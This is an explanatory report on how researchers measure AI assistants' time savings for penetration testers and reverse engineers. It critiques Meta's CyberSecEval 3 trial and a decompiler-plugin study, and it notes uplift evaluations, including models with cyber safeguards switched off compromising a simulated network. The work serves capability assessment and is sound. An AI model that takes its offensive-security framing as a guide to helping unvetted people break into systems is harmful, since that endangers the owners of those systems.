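# How much faster AI assistants make human penetration testers

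## What penetration testers do and how time savings are measured

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find and report its weaknesses before someone hostile finds them. Penetration testers do this professionally, using much the same tools and techniques as criminals. The UK government's definition of the skill, *Penetration testing*, describes it as a way for a system's owner to gain assurance about its security by having someone competent try to breach it.

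Language models can now help with much of this work, from explaining an unfamiliar error message to drafting the final report. Speed uplift is the time this help saves a person, while completion uplift is the increase in the share of people who finish a task. Data on one often include much of the other, which causes most of the difficulty in measuring time savings.

### The phases of a test

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security authority, runs a penetration testing scheme called CHECK. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* describes the scheme as meant for government departments, other public bodies and critical national infrastructure. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), which sets the rules for approved companies, describes in fair detail how a professional test runs.

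A penetration test starts with scoping, in which the testing company and the customer agree which system to test, which threats to consider, what technologies the system contains and what types of test to run. They also agree how long the engagement will last, before anyone knows how hard the target will be to break into. The testers then draw up a strategy that prioritizes the areas of greatest risk.

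Reconnaissance comes next. Testers list the devices on the network, find out which ports (the numbered channels through which a machine accepts connections) are open, and identify the services behind them. They use this information to look for weaknesses, which they classify and rank. Exploitation means using a weakness to do something the system's owner never intended. If it succeeds, testers usually try to gain higher privileges and reach other machines, as a real intruder would. A series of dependent steps from first contact to full compromise is called an attack chain, and one difficult step delays all the steps that follow it.

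Afterwards the testers remove what they left on the system and write a long report. NCSC wants it to include a summary that a non-technical reader can follow, along with a severity rating (from high down to informational) and a solution for each vulnerability.

The leader of a CHECK team is responsible for the whole engagement and must hold at least the "Principal" title of the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. Other members need the lower "Practitioner" title, and everyone needs security clearance. Teams may use automated scanners freely, but NCSC does not accept heavy reliance on scanner output without a tester's interpretation. Testers working "without AI" in any comparison therefore already have a great deal of software.

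Experiments seldom reproduce the whole job. Many use capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice target to recover a hidden string called the flag. These challenges normally involve no scoping meeting or client report, so time savings measured on them cover only the middle of a professional engagement.

### Assistants and agents

An assistant is a language model that answers a person's questions while the person does the work. The tester describes what a scan found and the model suggests where to look next, but the tester decides what to do, types the command and reads the result. An agent is a language model that runs tools and takes steps itself, with a person directing or checking it.

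The same model can serve as an assistant or as an agent. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) gave volunteers Meta's Llama 3 as a chatbot "copilot" for hacking challenges. In a separate test, it let Llama 3 write and execute commands on its own, choosing each one based on the results of the previous ones. Findings about assistants may not hold for agents. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* was a randomised trial with 157 participants. A later paper, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), concluded that the AI of April 2026 had made offensive capabilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 had.

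### Clocks and ratios

Someone working with an assistant is busy for nearly the whole task, so one measure of time is enough. An agent can work for hours while its operator does something else, so the choice of measure matters a great deal. Wall-clock time is the total time from start to finish, whether the person or the AI is working. Active operator time is the time the person spends working, excluding periods when only the AI works. Throughput is the amount of work completed in a given period, such as targets examined per day.

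These measures can give very different results, as an invented example shows. A target takes a tester five hours by hand. With an agent, the tester spends 20 minutes writing instructions, the agent runs alone for three hours, and the tester then spends 40 minutes checking the results. Wall-clock time falls from five hours to four, which makes the work 1.25 times as fast, while active operator time falls from five hours to one, a fivefold improvement. If the tester instead starts three agents on three such targets, one after another, and checks the results in turn, all three targets are done after five hours and 20 minutes. By hand they would take 15 hours, so throughput is 2.8 times as high.

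METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has met this problem in its studies of software developers. Some said they found it hard to report how long a task took because they would turn to an unrelated task while the agent was busy (METR, 2026). METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) addressed this by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person had typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if several agents were running. A language model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same output. For seven METR staff, the ratio of estimated time to counted time ranged from about 1.5 to about 13, and the person with the highest ratio also ran the most agents at once.

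METR treats those figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity because people give an agent the jobs it is good at, including some they would otherwise have left undone. In a small sample from one staff member, such extra work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. A penetration tester who has an agent probe every minor part of a network, because asking takes no effort, would inflate the measured speedup in the same way.

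The ratio itself is simple. If T(without) is the time a task takes without AI and T(with) the time it takes with AI, the speed-up ratio is

S = T(without) / T(with)

and the share of the original time saved is

time saved = 1 − 1/S.

A ratio of 2.0 means the work takes half the time. The table converts some other ratios, including 1.4 for all teams and 4.1 for elite teams, which come from Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*.

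| Speed-up ratio | Time saved | A ten-hour task now takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 29% | 7.1 hours |
| 2.2 | 55% | 4.5 hours |
| 4.1 | 76% | 2.4 hours |

The gap between two large ratios exaggerates the difference in time saved. Going from 2.2 to 4.1 nearly doubles the ratio but saves only about two more hours on a ten-hour task. A ratio below one means the work took longer with AI. In METR's first study of experienced open-source developers, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, a ratio of 0.84.

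When an assistant speeds up only one phase, the whole engagement speeds up by less. If exploitation takes ten hours of a 40-hour engagement and an assistant makes it 2.2 times as fast, the engagement shrinks to about 34.5 hours, which is 1.16 times as fast. Averaging speedup ratios across tasks can mislead. If a one-hour task drops to 15 minutes and a ten-hour task stays at ten hours, the average ratio is 2.5, although the tester has saved only 45 minutes out of 11 hours.

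### Parallel-group and crossover trials

A tester can attempt a target for the first time only once, so researchers can observe the time taken with an AI assistant, T(with), or the time taken without one, T(without), but not both. They have to estimate the missing time from other data.

In a parallel-group trial, researchers randomly assign each participant to work either with or without AI, then compare the two groups. Random assignment means that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. Those differences can still be large when the groups are small, because people vary widely in their skill at breaking into computers.

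In a crossover trial, every participant works under both conditions in random order. Each serves as their own control, so differences between participants drop out of the comparison. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this advantage with ten hypothetical patients who receive treatments A and B. Measurements average 8.7 higher under A than under B, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.2 to 10.2, which is narrow for ten people. In theory, a crossover trial needs at most half as many participants as a parallel trial for the same precision.

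The drawback of testing each person both with and without AI is that the order of the sessions matters. Let d be the time AI saves and L the time people save in their second session because they have warmed up. People who start without AI will appear to save d + L, since AI and practice both speed up their second session, while those who start with AI will appear to save d − L. If half the participants follow each order, L cancels out and the average saving is d. If everyone starts without AI, the researcher measures d + L and cannot separate the two. Wan and colleagues used that fixed order in their trial, and they list learning from the first session among the factors that may have affected the second.

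Even when the order of the sessions is balanced, a tester who learns a technique from the assistant in the first session can use it unaided in the second, which makes the session without AI look too fast and the benefit of AI too small. Li and colleagues describe this as a carryover effect. Medical researchers can often wait for one drug to wear off before they start the next, but testers keep what they have learned. A tester's second attempt at the same challenge also reveals little, so the two sessions need different targets, and it is hard to guarantee that these are similarly difficult.

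METR's developer studies instead randomize whether the developer may use AI for each task. In the later study, however, 30% to 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR thinks the missing tasks probably make the measured speed-up too small.

### People who run out of time

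Unfinished work is a worse problem in hacking experiments than in most others, because the targets are hard and many participants never get in. In a hypothetical trial, twenty testers attack the same practice target with an eight-hour limit, ten without AI and ten with it. Two of the testers without AI finish, at 2 and 4 hours, and six of those with AI finish, at 1.5, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 7.5 hours.

| | Without AI | With AI | Speed-up ratio |
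|---|---|---|---|
| Finished within 8 hours | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | |
| Mean time of those who finished | 3.0 hours | 5.0 hours | 0.60 |
| Mean time, counting the rest at 8 hours | 7.0 hours | 6.2 hours | 1.13 |

A completers-only comparison, which counts only the people who finished, wrongly makes AI appear to have slowed everybody down. Without AI, only the two quickest people finished, in 2 and 4 hours. With AI, the first two finished in 1.5 and 3 hours, followed by four more who would probably have failed otherwise. Those four late finishes raise the average. Random assignment made the original groups of ten comparable, but the researcher lost that comparability by keeping only those who succeeded. This practice is fairly common in medicine. Li and colleagues examined 62 crossover trials with missing data and found that 52 simply dropped the participants concerned.

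Statisticians call the unfinished attempts censored, meaning that the researcher knows the person needed more than eight hours but not how much more. The last row of the table includes these attempts and counts each as eight hours, which reverses the result. This gives a conservative estimate of the time AI saves, because the unfinished attempts would all have taken longer than eight hours and more of them were in the group without AI.

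The answer also depends on the time limit. If the organisers had stopped this trial after four hours, each group would have had two finishers, the means would have been 3.8 and 3.65 hours, and the benefit of AI would have almost vanished. An average like this is of little use unless the limit is reported with it. Peto, Pike and colleagues (1977) went further in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, writing that average survival times "should almost never be cited".

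They recommended a survival curve, which in medicine shows the share of patients still alive over time and here shows the share of testers still working on the target. Both curves begin at 100%. The curve for the group without AI drops to 90% at two hours and to 80% at four, then stays there until the end. The AI group's curve falls in six steps to 40%. It is lower from three hours onwards, apart from a tie between four and five hours. Both curves include the testers who did not finish. The area under each curve up to eight hours equals the mean from the table, 7.0 hours without AI and 6.2 with it. The median is less helpful here. Half of the AI group has finished by seven hours, but the other curve never falls to 50%, so that group has no median.

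The curve can also account for people who leave before finishing. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021) explains the standard method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. Each time someone finishes, the number of people still working is divided by the number who were working just before. The curve's value is the product of these fractions so far. Suppose one of the testers without AI is called away at three hours. That tester is counted in the fractions up to then, but not afterwards. At four hours, eight people are still working and one of them finishes, so the curve drops from 90% to 0.9 × 7/8, or about 79%.

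This works only if testers' reasons for leaving are unrelated to how the task is going. A tester who is called to a meeting causes no problem, but one who gives up at three hours because the target seems hopeless does. The only remedy Peto and colleagues had for losses of that kind was to prevent them.

The log-rank test measures how easily chance alone could produce the difference between two curves. If AI made no difference, everyone still working just before a finish would be equally likely to be the one who finishes. At 1.5 hours, ten people are still working in each group, so the AI group's expected share of that finish is 10/20, or 0.5. By 7.5 hours, five people are left in the AI group and eight in the other, so its expected share is 5/13, or 0.38. Over all eight finishes, the expected shares add up to 3.7 with AI and 4.3 without, compared with 6 and 2 actual finishes.

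Squaring each group's gap, dividing it by the fair share and adding the two results gives 2.6. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 11% of the time. The conventional threshold is 5%, which requires a value of at least 3.84. So a hacking study with only 20 participants can fall short of statistical significance even when three times as many people succeed with AI as without it.

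A large trial in biology used these methods. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to eight weeks of bench work with or without language models. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, and the average time computed from the curves was about six days shorter. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the others finished the core sequence of three tasks, which left few completion times to compare, and the researchers found no significant difference in time.

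Hong and colleagues counted 25 people as not having finished because they dropped out or missed too many sessions. The difference in success at growing cells just missed statistical significance when everyone was included (P = 0.059), but was significant among regular attenders alone (P = 0.025).

### Gains that a clock misses

Time savings may not capture all the benefits of AI help, because it may improve the quality of work without making it faster. *AI and the future of work*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a pilot trial in which 500 people recruited online did ordinary workplace tasks, some of them with a language model from early 2025. Participants with AI scored 25% more points for the quality of their work and 61% more points per minute, but the difference in how long they took was not statistically significant.

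The overall figure combines four tasks with different results. In the monitoring and specification-drafting tasks, quality rose by 22% and 23%, with no significant change in time. In a task about explaining information to others, time fell by 42%, a speed-up ratio of 1.7, with no significant change in quality. A planning task showed no significant effects. Measuring time alone would have missed the improvement in the first two tasks.

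If points rose by 25% and points per minute by 61%, the typical time must have fallen by roughly 22%. The trial found "no significant difference" in time evidently because it was too small to distinguish a reduction of that size from chance. AISI calls the results preliminary.

The same thing could easily happen in penetration testing. Tester and customer agree on the length of an engagement in advance, and a tester who gets through the first half of a ten-day test in three days will probably spend the spare time examining more of the system. The engagement then lasts ten days with or without AI. A rate such as AISI's points per minute would reflect the extra work, but it treats ten points in five minutes as equal to 20 points in ten. Security findings do not add up this way, because one weakness that lets an intruder take over the whole network is worth more to the customer than any number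 of trivial ones.

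## Meta's 2024 trial with novice and expert attackers

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3 405B, then the largest model in its Llama 3 family, for anyone to download. To find out how much the model would help someone break into computers, Meta's security researchers timed 62 people attacking practice targets without it and then with it. Wan and colleagues published the results in CyberSecEval 3. The study was an early attempt to measure this help for both beginners and experienced attackers. CyberSecEval 3 cites earlier work, including an account of a single penetration test with ChatGPT 3.5.

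Novices appeared to save more time than experts, but the trial could not show whether the model was the reason.

### Recruitment and skill groups

The researchers advertised the study in Meta's internal interest groups, only some of which were about security. Of the 141 employees who volunteered, 97 were eligible, meaning they worked full time, knew how to use a Linux terminal and lived in a country where Meta had approved the study. The researchers scheduled 85 of them, and 62 completed both halves of a session. The results cover only those 62, so they leave out anyone who gave up partway.

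The researchers sorted volunteers into 31 experts and 31 novices based on their self-reported experience of attacking computers, and did not tell them which group they were in. Experience that counted towards expert status included professional penetration testing or similar work, capture-the-flag challenges that imitate a penetration test, and a practical hacking certificate such as the OSCP. The researchers classed everyone else as novices, whatever their job.

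Under this definition, an engineer who used Linux every day but had never attacked a machine counted as a novice, despite starting well ahead of most beginners. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that Meta employees may not be typical of novice or expert attackers.

### Two machines, an hour each

Each volunteer spent an hour attacking one machine using a search engine. After a break of five to ten minutes, they spent another hour attacking a different machine using both a search engine and Llama 3. In each hour, the goal was to run commands as root, the account with full control of a Linux system.

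The two targets, Wifinetic and Antique, came from Hack The Box, a website that hosts practice machines. Most of the site's users had rated them in the three easiest of ten difficulty categories. Half of each group attacked Wifinetic first and the other half attacked Antique first, so any difference in difficulty between the machines should roughly cancel out.

Llama 3 ran in a chat window with no connection to the hacking tools, so volunteers copied text back and forth. Meta used a version without moderation and did not tell volunteers which model it was. The answers were slow by today's standards. In one exchange that Wan and colleagues reproduce, the model took 37 seconds to answer a question about a printer's known weaknesses. Ten waits that long would take about six minutes of the hour.

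Volunteers timed themselves through four phases:

| Phase | When the reviewer counted it as complete |
|---|---|
| Network reconnaissance | A network scan had found the relevant open ports |
| Vulnerability identification | The volunteer had found the correct weakness or password |
| Exploitation | The volunteer had run a first command on the target as an ordinary user |
| Privilege escalation | The volunteer had run a first command as root |

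The study lead then read everything each volunteer had typed, corrected the times and removed any phase that did not meet the criteria. This check was especially important for the second phase because, under the instructions, volunteers had finished it once they had an idea of what to attack, which is much easier than finding the right weakness.

### Results

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
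| Phases completed with the model, compared with without it | 22% more (39 against 32) | 6% fewer |
| Average time saved per phase completed in both hours | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| Log-rank p value | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The 22% increase for novices amounts to seven more phases among 31 people. Their completion rate rose from 26% to 31% of the 124 phases they could have completed in each hour. The average novice completed about one phase in each hour. No novice completed the fourth phase in either hour, so none gained full control of a machine.

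Wan and colleagues report the time savings in minutes but not the average times they were calculated from, so readers can't work out a speed-up ratio. Saving 9 minutes and 12 seconds would be a 2.6-fold speed-up on a phase that otherwise took 15 minutes, but only a 1.4-fold speed-up on one that took 30.

The difference was not statistically significant for either group in the log-rank test. If the model had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the novices' about a third of the time, and one at least as large as the experts' three quarters of the time. Novices seemed to benefit most in the second phase, vulnerability identification, but the difference there was not significant either.

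*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main technical paper on the model, reports "insignificant uplift" for both groups and does not mention the time savings. The trial was too small to show that the model made little difference. For novices, a rough calculation that treats every completed phase as an independent event gives a 95% confidence interval from about 24% fewer phases with the model to about 94% more. Wan and colleagues say that they could have detected only large effects, and that a shortage of staff, volunteers and Hack The Box accounts kept the trial smaller than they wanted.

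The ordinary log-rank test may also have made a real effect harder to detect, because it treats the two hours as though different people had taken part in each. The same people took part in both, so an analysis that compared each person with themselves would probably have been more sensitive.

### Phases missing from the time comparison

The average saving of 9 minutes and 12 seconds includes only phases that the same novice completed both with and without the model. Novices completed 32 phases without the model, so the average covers at most 32 phases and excludes at least seven of the 39 they completed with it.

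Those are the phases in which help may matter most. A novice working alone might finish reconnaissance in 20 minutes, then spend the remaining 40 looking for a weakness and find nothing. With the model, the same novice might take 12 minutes for reconnaissance and 15 to find a weakness. The average would include the eight minutes saved on reconnaissance but leave out the second phase, because there is no completion time without the model to compare with. Yet if the two machines were equally hard, the model saved this person at least 25 minutes on the second phase and got them past the point where they had been stuck.

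The comparison can hide harm in the same way. Experts completed fewer phases with the model but were faster on the phases they completed both times. If an expert completed a phase alone and then failed it with the model, the number of completed phases fell, but the average time saved did not change.

Wan and colleagues were unimpressed by the novices' time savings because the phases novices may have completed faster would not have taken them much longer without the model. Faster reconnaissance is also of limited use to someone who then cannot get into the machine.

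They also drew survival curves for each phase, which do include unfinished attempts. But the clock for each phase started when the person finished the previous phase, while the hour ended at the same time for everyone. Someone who spent 50 minutes on reconnaissance had only ten minutes left to find a weakness. Slower people therefore tended to drop out of the later curves earliest, which makes those curves unreliable. Measuring every phase from the start of the hour would have avoided this.

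### Practice and the order of the stages

Everyone worked without the model first, so the measured savings include whatever people gained from an hour of practice. Novices would probably have improved more than experts in the second hour even if Llama 3 had saved nobody any time, which could explain why they seemed to benefit more. Someone who has attacked dozens of practice machines learns little from another hour, but some of the novices may never have attacked one before.

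Other factors may have biased the results against the model. Some early sessions overran, so people with a meeting afterwards could have hurried through the second hour. One volunteer waited for the model to finish its answers in case the researchers wanted the complete text. Tiredness may have slowed people too. An outage forced seven of the 31 experts to do the second part on a later day, when they would no longer have been warmed up.

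The data cannot show how far these influences offset one another. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences could be due to the model, chance or some bias they did not measure. Varying the order of the two stages, as they varied the order of the machines, would have controlled for the average effect of practice.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against using "human uplift study" as another name for a randomised controlled trial. Meta's study illustrates the difference, because the researchers randomised the order of the machines but not whether people worked with or without AI. The paper also criticises the word "uplift" because it presupposes that AI improves performance. Meta's experts completed slightly fewer phases with AI, though that could easily be chance.

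### What the volunteers thought

Novices were more enthusiastic about the model than experts were. In a survey at the end of each session, 22 of the 31 novices said that it had reduced the mental effort required, compared with 13 of the 31 experts. Six experts and two novices said that it had increased the effort. Twenty-two novices and 17 experts said that they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model. After the researchers corrected for the number of questions tested, the reduction in mental effort for novices was the only statistically significant benefit.

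These opinions were a poor guide to how much time people had saved. People who were faster with the model rated it slightly better, but the strongest correlation that Wan and colleagues list is 0.19, which means the ratings account for less than 4% of the variation in time saved.

One expert said the model was good at evaluating possible next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits to try. Meta found a similar weakness in its separate test of Llama 3 models as agents. In 85 runs against a Windows server, the models were efficient at finding open ports and network services, but every attempt at exploitation failed. An assistant with those abilities could speed up the start of an attack but would be much less useful to someone stuck partway through.

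### Later models and the hypothesis about novices

Other models of the time had similar limits. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models, including Llama 3.1 405B, as agents on 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. Without hints, none solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025.

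Meta's figures can't be used to estimate how much time a current model would save, because models have become much more capable since the trial. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, compromised a well-defended simulated network without human help in every completed run. Freely downloadable models, such as Llama 3, have improved too. On a set of narrower cyber tasks, AISI found that two recent ones matched leading closed models released four or five months earlier.

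Whether AI saves novices more time than experts was still worth testing with better models and a better design. This is harder to test than whether AI saves either group any time. In Meta's data, the two groups' average savings differ by 7 minutes and 28 seconds. If both averages have the same margin of error, the margin on that difference is about 1.4 times as large. A trial big enough to detect a saving within each group could therefore still be too small to show that one group saved more.

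RAND later compared novices with more technical participants in a trial that did randomise access to AI. Among people who completed a challenge, novices again had the larger speed-up, but the result was again not statistically significant.

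## A controlled study of reverse engineers, 24 novices and 24 experts

Meta gave every volunteer the model in the second hour. A later study of 48 people avoided that problem by randomly choosing which of two tasks each person did with AI. The tasks involved reverse engineering, or working out what compiled software does without its source code. The researchers found a statistically significant gain for novices but not for experts. However, they measured understanding per minute, which is not quite the same as time saved.

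### Reading software without its source code

Programmers write software in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of instructions that a processor can run. The binary often contains none of the names and comments that made the source code readable. A decompiler can turn it back into something that looks like C, but a function for decrypting data might be named "sub_2609" and its variables v4 and v5, so the reverse engineer has to work out its purpose from the arithmetic.

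Penetration testers need reverse engineering when a target runs software whose source code they cannot see and no published weakness applies to it. They must first get a copy of the program, find a mistake in it and work out what would trigger it. Y-Security's *Mobile App Tampering and Reverse Engineering* says that reverse engineering was traditionally a complementary skill for security testers, but that mobile app tests increasingly require it. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, covers mobile app testing and reverse engineering in the same manual.

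This kind of work is hard to time. In *Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI* (2025), the researchers based their estimates of time saved on their own experience because they considered precise measurement impossible, and they thought an estimate could easily be off by a day.

### The survey and the experiment

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) began with an online survey of 153 reverse engineers. About two thirds said that language models were useful some of the time, and the most common request was for a function summary. The researchers then built six common uses into a plugin for IDA Pro, a widely used decompiler. Users could right-click to ask the model to summarise a function, identify a known algorithm, suggest names for functions or variables, look for vulnerabilities, or explain a library function. The plugin also had a chat window.

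Of the survey respondents, 51 took part in the experiment, and the researchers discarded three invalid submissions. The remaining 48 participants were 24 self-described experts and 24 self-described novices. The experts averaged six years' experience and the novices two, so the novices had already done a fair amount of reverse engineering, whereas some of Meta's novices may never have attacked a machine before. The researchers recruited most participants through personal and professional contacts, including students, academics and staff of six security companies.

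Each participant analysed two binaries, one with the plugin and one without, in random order. One binary, RPC, imitates a server that accepts commands through a custom protocol. The other, Secrets, is an encrypted file manager. Each has 26 functions and between 400 and 500 lines of code, and each protects a flag with flawed security. Participants read the code, without running the program or using a debugger, and wrote an explanation of how someone could recover the flag. They did not have to recover it themselves.

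Participants worked online at times they chose, while software recorded their clicks, the functions they opened and the names they changed. The clock ran from when they clicked "Start" until they clicked "Finish", so the times presumably include any interruptions. In total, the researchers recorded 109 hours of work and 1,517 interactions with the models.

Participants could choose GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini Pro, with GPT-4o as the default for anyone unsure. The study ran in 2024 and 2025, and Basque and colleagues won a Distinguished Paper Award for it at NDSS 2026, a computer security conference.

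### Points per minute

Two researchers scored every write-up out of eight. Seven of the points were for specific insights, such as naming an algorithm or noticing a flaw, and the eighth was for a fully correct solution. The scorers agreed on 753 of 768 points. They then calculated a comprehension rate, which the paper usually calls an understanding rate:

comprehension rate = score / minutes spent

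Someone who earns four points in 50 minutes could double their points per minute by earning the same four points in 25 minutes, which is a speed-up ratio of 2.0, or by earning eight points in 50 minutes, which is a ratio of 1.0. Basque and colleagues report average session times of 65 to 71 minutes, depending on the group and the binary, but they don't separate sessions with AI from sessions without it. Readers can't tell how much of any gain in points per minute came from speed.

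Participants also chose when to stop. Someone who earns two easy points in ten minutes and then stops has a rate of 0.2 points per minute, twice that of someone who earns seven points in 70 minutes and almost solves the challenge. Short sessions like the first can raise an average of rates. Novices' rates averaged about 0.055 across all sessions, but their average score divided by their average time is about 0.044.

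The choice of which insights earned points may also have favoured AI. Five of the 14 specific insights across the two binaries were identifications of standard algorithms, which language models do well. The conference slides for *Decompiling the Synergy* show a model summarising a page of unlabelled arithmetic in one sentence as TEA, a published encryption algorithm. When models suggested names for functions that implemented known algorithms, 85% of the names were right, compared with 66% of the names people chose. (The paper gives the p value for this difference as 0.4 but calls the difference significant, so 0.4 is probably a misprint.) A participant using AI could earn these points quickly and still be far from finding the flag.

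### Novices' gain and experts' lack of one

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 8, all sessions | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Change in comprehension rate with AI | 98.55% higher (p = 0.03) | Slightly higher, not significant |
| Among the ten highest rates with AI | 5 | 5 |
| Among the ten lowest rates with AI | 9 | 1 |

Novices averaged 0.07 points per minute with AI and 0.04 without it. Those rounded figures give an increase of 75%, so the 98.55% must come from more precise ones.

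Basque and colleagues report an effect size of 0.38 but no confidence interval. They call the effect "medium", which fits a measure called Cliff's delta that compares every session in one group with every session in the other. If that is the measure they used, a randomly chosen novice session with AI had a higher rate than a randomly chosen one without AI about 69% of the time. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 84% for that figure, where 50% would mean no difference. AI probably helped novices, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

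The claim that AI brought novices up to expert level is weaker. It rests on finding no statistically significant difference between novices with AI and experts, with or without AI. With only 24 people in each group, a sizeable difference could easily go undetected. Many novices were also still far behind when using AI. Nine of the ten people with the lowest rates when using AI were novices. Those ten averaged 0.02 points per minute, compared with 0.17 for the top ten.

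The results also don't establish that novices gained more than experts. The researchers tested each group separately and report no direct test of the difference between the groups' gains. Similar true gains can produce a significant result in one group and not in the other. Like Meta's log-rank test, their methods ignore that the same people worked both with and without AI.

A small study of a different tool found a similar pattern. In *ALT4Decompile* (2025), 12 people judged the output of an AI-improved decompiler. The least experienced benefited most, while professionals with more than four years' experience gave it lower ratings. The ratings were opinions about readability, and the study did not measure time.

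Participants' opinions didn't match the measurements in the larger study either. Of the 48 participants, 44 agreed that AI had helped them understand functions faster. Those 44 must include at least 20 of the 24 experts, but the experts' overall rate barely changed. The experts may have been right about some individual functions.

### Faster on standard algorithms, slower on custom code

The time experts spent on six functions differed significantly with and without AI. Four of the six implemented standard algorithms, including TEA and Base64, a common way of encoding data as text, and experts got through those four much faster with AI. *Decompiling the Synergy* gives the speed-up as up to 2.4 times in its abstract and "at least 248% faster" in its results section. EURECOM, a French research institute whose staff worked on the study, says two to three times in its plain-language summary.

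The other two functions were custom code, and experts were at least 314% slower on them with AI. The experts went back to one of these functions, which handles requests to the server, up to 14 more times on average.

The time AI saves on standard functions can easily be lost on custom ones. Experts averaged about two and a half minutes per function. If AI makes them 2.4 times as fast on three standard functions that would each take that long, they save a little over four minutes in a session of more than an hour. If one custom function takes 3.14 times as long, which is the mildest reading of "314% slower", they lose more than five minutes.

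EURECOM says that experts often spent the time they saved on custom or unfamiliar code. That would be sensible, since the weaknesses in both binaries were in custom code, such as the code that derives encryption keys in Secrets. But the experts' comprehension rate did not rise significantly, so it is unclear whether any extra attention helped.

The plugin may instead have caused the delay by giving vague or misleading answers that experts had to check. When naming functions that did not implement known algorithms, models were right 57% of the time and people 65%, but the difference was not statistically significant. One expert called the models "a hit or miss on usefulness". Clicks and viewing times aren't enough to tell whether experts stayed longer on custom code because they had time to spare or because the AI had confused them.

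### What false leads cost

Basque and colleagues found at least one misunderstanding in 20 of the 96 write-ups (21%), ten from sessions with AI and ten from sessions without it. By that measure, AI made people no more likely to misunderstand the program. The paper doesn't support the claim in EURECOM's summary that in about 20% of sessions, participants pursued false ideas from the model, such as nonexistent bugs, and spent up to twice as long as a result.

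The evidence for false leads from AI comes from three people. Each asked the model to look for vulnerabilities in RPC, received a report of a buffer overflow (a common type of memory error) that did not exist, and repeated it in the write-up. They spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions involved, which would add nearly six minutes to a function that normally takes two and a half. According to the slides, all three then submitted a wrong solution early, so their sessions could have looked fast if only total time had been measured.

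Participants used the vulnerability feature only 34 times, so three false reports is a rate of about 9%. In the slides, Basque and colleagues describe this as three detected hallucinations in 1,517 responses, or less than 1%, which makes the problem look rarer than it was because most of those responses were summaries and suggested names.

Participants probably recognized other hallucinations before they finished. One expert recalled the model reporting a different kind of memory error that did not exist. A tester could lose 20 minutes ruling out such a report, but the mistake would not count as a detected hallucination because it would never reach the write-up.

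People who used the vulnerability feature more tended to score lower, with a correlation of -0.35 (p = 0.01). The false reports may explain part of this. But the researchers did not randomise who used which feature, and people who are already stuck have more reason to ask a model to find the bug, so low understanding could also have led to the requests.

### Asking early and naming functions by hand

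Some participants asked the model all their questions about a function when they first opened that function, and did not ask again when they returned to it. Their comprehension rate averaged 0.13, about 63% higher than the 0.08 average for all participants when using AI. Since that 0.08 includes the people who asked early, the others must have averaged about 0.06, less than half the rate of those who asked early.

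Nine of the ten people with the highest rates worked this way. The researchers noticed the habit among those top performers and then tested it on the same participants, which makes a strong result more likely. The habit may also be a sign of skill, since people who are lost keep asking about a function that others understand from the first summary. The top ten averaged 1.7 questions per function and the bottom ten 3.4. Researchers would have to assign some people to ask early and others to wait before anyone could recommend early questions as a way to save time.

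Participants who scored higher also tended to name more functions and variables by hand. With AI, the average number of names, comments and data types recovered rose from 41 to 67 for novices and from 54 to 84 for experts, but those the model added directly did not correlate with understanding. The most promising combination was asking the model for a summary and then choosing a name oneself, which was associated with a higher comprehension rate. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name helps because it forces the analyst to commit to an idea of what the function does. If they are right, a plugin that renames everything automatically may save typing but little of the work of understanding the code.

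### Two small programs and older models

Participants were less convinced by the challenges than the paper's main text suggests. The main text reports that 81% considered them representative of real software and 87% considered them similarly difficult. In the appendix, both figures are 31 out of 48 (65%), and 12 participants disagreed that the difficulty was similar.

Average scores were more than a point higher on RPC than on Secrets in both groups, but scores in the sessions without AI did not differ significantly between the binaries. If the scores without AI were about equal, and half the participants had AI on each binary, people with AI must have scored about 2.5 points more on RPC than on Secrets. AI may therefore have helped a great deal with RPC and much less with Secrets. The paper does not report how many people had AI on each binary. If more people had it on RPC, the higher scores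 there would have made AI look more useful than it was.

The novice and expert labels are based on self-reports. The researchers checked them by comparing scores from sessions without AI, but the averages they report, 3.12 and 4.79, match those for all sessions, so they seem to have included the AI sessions by mistake. The labels still look reasonable, since experts scored higher on both binaries.

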